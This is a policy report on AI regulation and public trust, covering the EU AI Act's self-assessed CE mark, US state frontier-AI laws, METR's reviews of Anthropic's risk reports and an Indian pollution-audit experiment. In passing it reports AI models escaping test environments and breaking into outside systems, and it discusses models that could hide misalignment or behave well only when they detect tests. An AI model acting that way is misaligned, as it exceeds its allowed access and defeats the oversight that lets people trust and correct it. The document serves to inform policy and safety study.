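| Sign the declaration and attach the CE mark | Maker |
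| Monitor the tool in use | Maker and employer |
| Investigate, order changes and impose fines | Public authorities |

No outsider has to examine the tool before it goes on sale. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers had little experience with risks of this kind, so the EU limited their role "at least in an initial phase". *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, explains that the Commission can later require outside assessment for recruitment tools and other high-risk uses, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough certifiers.

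Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, face a stricter rule. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a certifier that a government has approved. Makers of recruitment tools may assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. A lack of standards therefore means more outside checking of biometric systems, but leaves makers of recruitment tools with more freedom to interpret the law.

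A program needs a new assessment if its maker substantially modifies it. A program that keeps learning after its sale can change without a new assessment if the maker planned and documented the changes in advance. This system is closer to the checks linked to updates that AI experts wanted from certifiers than to an annual review. However, the maker initially decides whether a change is substantial.

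Public authorities take over once the program is on the market. National authorities will police most recruitment tools, and the Commission's AI Office will generally police those made by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and anyone will be able to search the database for registered tools. These measures should make the Act less prone to null compliance than New York's law. But private employers do not have to register the tools they use, so an applicant who is told only that "an AI system" is ranking résumés may not know which entry to look up.

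### What the mark attests

Article 3 of the Act defines the CE mark as the provider's own indication that a system conforms to the requirements. On a recruitment tool, the mark means the provider has declared the tool lawful. It does not mean that an official or an independent expert has tested it, that its rankings are accurate or that it is fairer than a competitor's.

Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. This number is the only visible sign of an outside check. A recruitment tool assessed only by its maker will have the letters without a number, and few people are likely to notice the difference.

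The preamble also gives the mark a commercial purpose, which is to let products that carry it move freely between EU countries. A program sold online has a digital mark, which users must be able to reach easily from the program's interface or through a code. The employer's recruiters use that interface, but an applicant who uploads a résumé to the employer's website will probably never see the mark. If the mark reassures anyone, it is more likely to be the recruiters, who are supposed to catch the program's mistakes. In the experiment with an AI that identified bacteria, a certificate made people slightly less vigilant before they had used the system.

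Unlike TRUSTe's privacy seal, the CE mark is compulsory, so adverse selection cannot arise in the same way. But a mark on every product does not help buyers choose. Suppose that 80 of 100 recruitment tools meet the requirements and all 100 carry the mark. A tool with the mark has an 80% chance of meeting the requirements, as a well-informed employer would have estimated without the mark. If authorities find ten of the bad tools and remove them from sale, 80 of the remaining 90 meet the requirements, or 89%. The mark is then better evidence, but only because somebody has checked the tools.

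### The position in December 2026

No recruitment tool needs a CE mark under the AI Act yet. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days before that date.

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
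| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most transparency rules, such as labels on deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 (postponed by 16 months) |
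| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2028 (postponed by a year) |

Companies already selling AI that generates text, images or sound had until December 2, 2026 to mark its output in a form that software can detect.

The EU said it postponed the high-risk rules because the harmonised standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that would apply the rules. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* identifies prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management, as the first Commission-requested standard to reach public consultation. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reported in 2026 that the standards were still being prepared. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published non-binding guides, including its *Quality management system guideline*.

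A quality management standard covers how a company organizes its work. It may require a procedure for testing a recruitment tool, but following the procedure does not guarantee a good result. Kahdan and colleagues found a preference for certificates that cover the AI application itself, and this limitation is a good reason for it.

The postponement also affects which tools the law will cover, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to new customers in 2028 without a conformity assessment, but a competitor that launches in January 2028 needs one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

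The Toxic Substances Control Act made a similar exception for chemicals already on the American market. The AI exemption should matter less because software changes much faster than chemicals. But it still gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

Enforcement has begun, but only for rules that already apply. Since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

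By October, accidents at AI companies had given the EU's AI rules their first enforcement test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, but no fines have been reported so far.

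Staffing may limit enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission plans to pay for more outside evaluation of models, which it expects to be available by 2027.

Recruitment tools will depend mostly on national authorities, many of which are further behind. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing which found that, by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact for market surveillance. The deadline had been August 2025.

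### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The best-known criticism of the Act's approach to trust is *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford. They argue that the EU treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". They call this view of trust simplistic and conclude that the EU is "overselling its regulatory ambition".

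The EU reasoned that rules would reduce the risks of AI, lower risks would increase trust, and greater trust would lead people to buy and use more of it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). Laux and colleagues, writing about the draft law, reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in public services, and found it uncertain that the Act could produce trust in this way. In an earlier version of the paper, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people might trust the AI in use more or less than it deserved.

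The recruitment tool shows why the two ideas differ. Whether an impact ratio of 0.8 is acceptable depends on what the tool saves the employer and whom its mistakes harm. The maker, which profits from sales, judges this first. A woman whom the tool ranks too low might judge differently. Even if she accepted that the risk is reasonable for society, she could still have good reason not to rely on the tool in her own case.

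Acceptability is also a yes-or-no decision, even though trustworthiness is a matter of degree. A tool that barely meets the requirements gets the same CE mark as one that far exceeds them.

Part of this criticism would apply to almost any safety law. No regulator can eliminate every risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The Delaney Clause and section 112 of the Clean Air Act show what can happen when a law requires regulators to eliminate all risk. The more specific problem with the AI Act is that the maker decides first, mostly out of public view, and then attaches a mark that the public could read as an official judgment.

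Defenders of the Act can reply that the mark, unlike TRUSTe's seal, is backed by law. The Act requires a maker to monitor its product after sale, report serious incidents and keep documentation that authorities can inspect. Authorities can order the maker to correct the product or take it off the market. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that defies it.

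A self-assessed mark can still have value, because companies tend to be more careful in a document that a regulator may later use against them. How careful they are depends on how likely they think an inspection is. For small and medium-sized companies that break the rules for high-risk systems, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of annual turnover. A recruitment software company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000. If complying would cost €200,000, the fine alone makes complying cheaper only if the company expects more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. The risk of a lawsuit or of losing access to the EU market adds to the pressure, but it also depends on somebody finding the problem.

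### The PIP breast implants

A CE mark can mislead people even when an outside certifier is involved. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold CE-marked breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents.

EU law required a notified body to assess the implants, and PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV assessed PIP's quality management system and, later, the implants' design documents. It visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and January 2008 and announced each visit beforehand. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

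The documents described a lawful product, so reading them more carefully would not have exposed the fraud, but checking purchase records might have. If each implant needs 300 grams of gel, 100,000 implants need 30 tonnes, so a company that made that many but bought only 10 tonnes of approved gel must have used something else. Announced visits also gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone.

The French medical devices regulator inspected PIP in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures. It found the unapproved silicone, which the certifier had missed, and stopped sales. By then the implants had been sold with certification for more than a decade. A 2012 review led by the medical director of England's National Health Service concluded that PIP implants were roughly two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other implants, but found no evidence of a long-term threat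 to health.

A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud in 2013. TÜV's liability was less clear. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000 and argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation from a certifier that failed to do so.

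Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it. A woman who chose the implants because of the mark would probably have been surprised to learn that the certifier had no general duty to test them.

The EU changed the rules on medical devices in a 2017 regulation that took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. National and EU experts also examine the notified bodies more closely. These changes address the weaknesses that PIP exploited.

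The AI Act uses the same system of marks and notified bodies but has less demanding rules for audits. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the outside assessment that some biometric systems need. The notified body examines the maker's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the maker through periodic audits. It may test the AI during these audits, but the Act does not require it to do so or to arrive unannounced. Recruitment tools do not need this outside assessment.

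The comparison has limits. PIP set out to deceive its certifier, while most makers of recruitment tools presumably want their tools to work. Software is also easier to test in one respect, because an authority can run thousands of fictional résumés through a program without visiting a factory. But the company can change the program the day after the test.

### Trust in the regulator

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to do so, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Most of the 25 countries are outside the EU, so many respondents were judging a regulator whose laws do not directly protect them.

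People can trust a regulator without trusting AI systems, and vice versa. One person might trust the EU because it is strict with products they consider dangerous, while another might happily use a chatbot but think that no government understands the technology. The same survey that found considerable confidence in the EU as a regulator also found a good deal of worry about AI. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 16% were more excited than concerned.

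Confidence in the regulator could still lead people to trust particular systems too much. Someone who trusts the EU and heard in 2024 that it had passed a strict AI law might assume that recruitment software already has to comply. The high-risk duties will begin three years and four months after the Act entered into force, and later still for some older tools. Until then, the law can affect what people believe about recruitment tools without requiring the tools to change.

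Whether it has done so is unknown. Pew's figures come from a single survey, conducted when only the first bans and a few other provisions applied, so they cannot show a change caused by the Act. No published study appears to have measured Europeans' trust in AI systems before and after the Act and compared it with trust elsewhere. It is also too early to measure how the high-risk duties have affected safety.

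Researchers have until December 2027 to collect baseline figures. They could ask applicants and recruiters how often they think these tools treat people fairly, and test a sample of tools with matched fictional résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnic background. Repeating both exercises in 2029 would show whether perceived fairness and test results had changed together. The exemption for older systems would provide a comparison group, since tools with and without the CE mark will be on sale at the same time. The comparison would be rough, because a company that doubts its tool could pass the assessment has the most reason to launch it before the deadline.

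## US state laws on frontier AI and the outside review of safety claims

The US Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU AI Act, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws mainly concern catastrophes and do not cover biased hiring software. California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

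These laws require companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and the state can fine companies that don't. Companies don't need a license or a mark to release a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Documents to publish | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model | Safety framework, report on each new model, audit results |
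| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The laws are alike because New York and Illinois largely followed California. New York first defined a large developer by the computing power it used. It later switched to a revenue test, which left fewer companies with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law still differs in its shorter reporting deadline and its new office's power to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Members of the public can also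 report incidents to that office, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher.

California counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few companies train models that large and also earn $500 million a year, so null compliance should be less of a problem than under New York City's hiring law. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a company that learns to train more efficiently could build an equally capable model below that threshold. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which state that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

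The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the larger company up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million. Fines for several violations could add up to more in the American states, but only the attorney general can seek them. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported when the Illinois bill passed that private citizens cannot sue under it.

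### Keeping a promise and being safe

All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework, which covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft.

Suppose two companies use the same 100-point test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One promises not to release any model that scores above 40, and the other sets its limit at 80. Each builds a model that scores 60. The stricter company would break the law by releasing its model, while the other could legally release an equally dangerous one.

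A company that must keep its promises therefore has a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists among the bill's sponsors, has accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of doing this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts his complaint that Anthropic had added a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its voluntary safety policy and contained nothing binding about models it uses only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the framework and recent changes to the voluntary policy as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may well do more than its framework requires, but California can enforce only what the framework contains.

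New York came closest to setting a minimum safety standard. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, repealed that version and replaced it with one closer to California's. The abandoned test might have been hard to enforce. A court struck down most of the EPA's 1989 asbestos rule, which shows how difficult it can be to prove that a risk is unreasonable.

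### What outsiders can learn from California's law

SB 53 has given outsiders frameworks and model reports to read and criticize, as Calvin did. They can learn much less about incidents, because companies report those confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, and the office's first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027. If the public hears of few incidents in a year, it therefore can't yet tell whether few occurred or few were reported.

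California's definition of a critical safety incident probably excludes some serious events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These cases may not qualify because they hurt nobody, and the definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

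The same episode shows the limits of a reporting deadline, which starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, until August, when its staff were gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have led Anthropic to find that case sooner. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

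### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked the strong "covert capabilities" needed to do great harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from milder kinds.

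Anthropic had four lines of evidence about severe hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It judged that each made the danger unlikely or somewhat unlikely, and that the danger was very unlikely overall. If four independent pieces of evidence each halve the odds of something, together they cut the odds to a sixteenth. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could undermine several of these lines at once, and the odds would fall much less. Anthropic listed this among the report's limitations, noting that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

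In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

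Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

METR described its review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all its conclusions.

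### Right answer, weak evidence

An earlier review is a clearer example of METR accepting a conclusion but rejecting the case for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are known to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

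METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that the report did not contain. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

The value of a reassuring report depends on how often the same methods would produce one if the risk were high. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to privacy seals. Suppose a company's methods always give a reassuring result when the risk is low, but also give one in 80% of cases when it is high. Better methods would give false reassurance in only 5% of those cases. The table shows how confident a reader of a reassuring report should be that the risk is low, for a model too limited to do much harm and for a more powerful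 one.

| | Limited model | Powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the report | 95% | 60% |
| After reassurance from poor methods | 96% | 65% |
| After reassurance from good methods | 99.7% | 97% |

Among 1,000 cases like the limited model, the poor methods would produce reassuring reports for all 950 low-risk cases and 40 of the 50 high-risk ones. Those reports would be right in 950 of 990 cases, or 96%, but readers could already have been 95% sure that the risk was low before reading them. With the powerful model, a reassuring report based on the same methods would be wrong about a third of the time.

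METR's agreement in October rested mostly on the equivalent of the table's top row, that an AI incapable of causing a catastrophe poses little risk whatever its goals are. Reviewers who accept this argument don't have to determine the AI's goals, which is harder. But the argument will stop applying as models become more capable, and a company used to favorable conclusions might not notice that it had lost the main reason for them.

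That reason may not hold for long. In November METR reviewed another part of the August report, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

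In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it left readers more certain than Anthropic was that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

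### Reviewers inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only a company's report depends on what the company put in it. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six reviewers could use company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

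Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says this arrangement exists because the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information. Some of that information would help malicious actors or competitors, but outsiders can examine it and report their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

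On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz thought that claim plausible.

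When outside reviewers get deeper access, more of what they learn is confidential, so more is withheld from the public. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review of its risk report, for which METR saw only the report itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This is both a safety reason and a commercial one, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

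METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also freely stated its main conclusions about risk. But much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of ambiguous evidence that they might have wanted to assess themselves.

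Redaction on that scale is avoidable. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what the report explicitly noted.

### How independent is METR?

Some critics think that METR cannot do the job Anthropic has given it. Amodei compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center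 that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published work is some evidence against capture. It wrote in both May and October that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a reviewer anxious to please would be unlikely to do. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low in both of those reviews and in November's, perhaps because it was low. Its independence will face a harder test when METR concludes that a risk is high and Anthropic disagrees, because METR can't stop a release and needs Anthropic's permission to keep reviewing.

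AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), thinks that outside evaluators are valuable but that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra argues that if experts have to rely on judgment, the evidence should be public so that others can check that judgment and develop standards from the evidence. Heavy redaction makes this harder, even when the reviewers are honest.

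### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. A large developer must hire an outside party every year to audit its compliance with the state's act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This deals with Gyges's point about permission, because a company will not be able to go without auditors, although it will still choose which ones to hire.

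The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its procedures work as intended. This improves on self-reporting because an auditor could discover, for example, that a company skipped a test its framework required, as TRUSTe skipped its annual reviews.

A compliance audit still checks only whether the company kept its own promises. If the framework bars models that score above 80 on the weapons test, and a new model scores 79, the auditor will find the company compliant. Nobody has to judge whether 80 was a sensible limit or whether the test measures the danger. People who read "passed an independent safety audit" as "experts found the model safe" would be making the same mistake as a patient who thought TÜV Rheinland had tested PIP's breast implants.

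The audits will also come late. Illinois legislators moved the date from 2027 to 2028 in amendments that responded to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5. The amendments also clarified who qualifies as an auditor and how to protect a company's secrets. It is reasonable to settle these questions in advance, but by 2028 the companies will have released several more generations of models.

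### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of disclosure laws can argue that regulators do not yet know enough to set a good safety standard. A numerical limit written into law in 2025 might now be too lax, too strict or irrelevant. Legislators can use published frameworks and incident reports to develop later rules. Publication also exposes companies to liability, because California's SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Before the law, a company could quietly drop a voluntary promise. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers or violations (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and they may be the only people who know that a company has broken its commitments.

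The speed of events gives this argument some support. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois added mandatory audits a little over nine months later. Published figures on what factories released had similarly helped bring about the stricter air pollution law of 1990.

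These laws are also more candid than the ones that Murray Edelman and John Dwyer criticized. In one of those, Congress promised an ample margin of safety from hazardous air pollutants. California's legislators wrote that they intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, and New York's used nearly the same words. California's official title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, describes the law well, but the titles in New York and Illinois contain the word "safety".

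The opposing argument is that a modest law can reduce demand for a stronger one. New York gave up its ban on unreasonably risky models and moved closer to California's approach, so California's law may have weakened New York's as well as encouraged it. Companies can also point to their compliance when legislators propose something tougher. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programs reduced support for stricter rules, and a law that companies helped shape might do the same. However, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, so not all companies want the weakest law available.

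It is unclear whether the laws have changed what most people believe about AI. Few people will read a framework or a 186-page risk report, so any effect on the public will come mainly from news coverage. After METR's October review, a headline announcing that independent experts agreed the risk was low would have been accurate, but it would have left readers more reassured than METR was. It would have been equally accurate to report that the experts found the company's evidence far from adequate, though readers might then have thought that METR considered the models dangerous.

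Legislators, journalists and investors are more likely to know that the laws exist, and their confidence matters because they influence future rules, including any federal law that could replace the state ones. By Mowshowitz's account, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. Illinois is more cautious about deferring to federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer may satisfy parts of the state law by complying with federal rules, but only if the state has found those rules substantially equivalent or stricter.

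## Designs that make public confidence follow verified performance

Illinois will require some AI developers to undergo audits but will let them choose their own auditors, as New York City already lets employers do. Auditors who depend on their clients for income have a reason to be lenient, as TRUSTe did. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors since 1996.

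### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures its air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had good safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

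In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. The other 240 kept the usual system.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who rechecked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% |
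| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

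Rechecking one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. An auditor who invents a single reading has an 80% chance of avoiding a recheck. If the colleges pick readings independently, an auditor who invents ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none will be rechecked.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants under the usual system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

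Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The last row of the table shows an estimate of how reliable a report of compliance was, assuming auditors never reported a reading within the limit as above it.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
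| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a report of compliance was true | 66% | 92% |

Honest audits made the plants look worse. Someone who saw only the auditors' figures would have concluded that plants under the new rules were dirtier, when they were probably a little cleaner. A government that judges an audit law by whether it raises public confidence could therefore abandon a good one.

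Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. The share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

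The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power or water. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% were. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to act on them. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, provides no penalty for a bad score.

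In a typical year, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the reform did not significantly change that. The experiment also did not measure public trust. The reports went to the plants and the regulator, so the people living downstream may never have heard of them.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together because 473 plants were too few to test each measure separately. The experiment therefore measured only their combined effect, and a government that copied only central payment could not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

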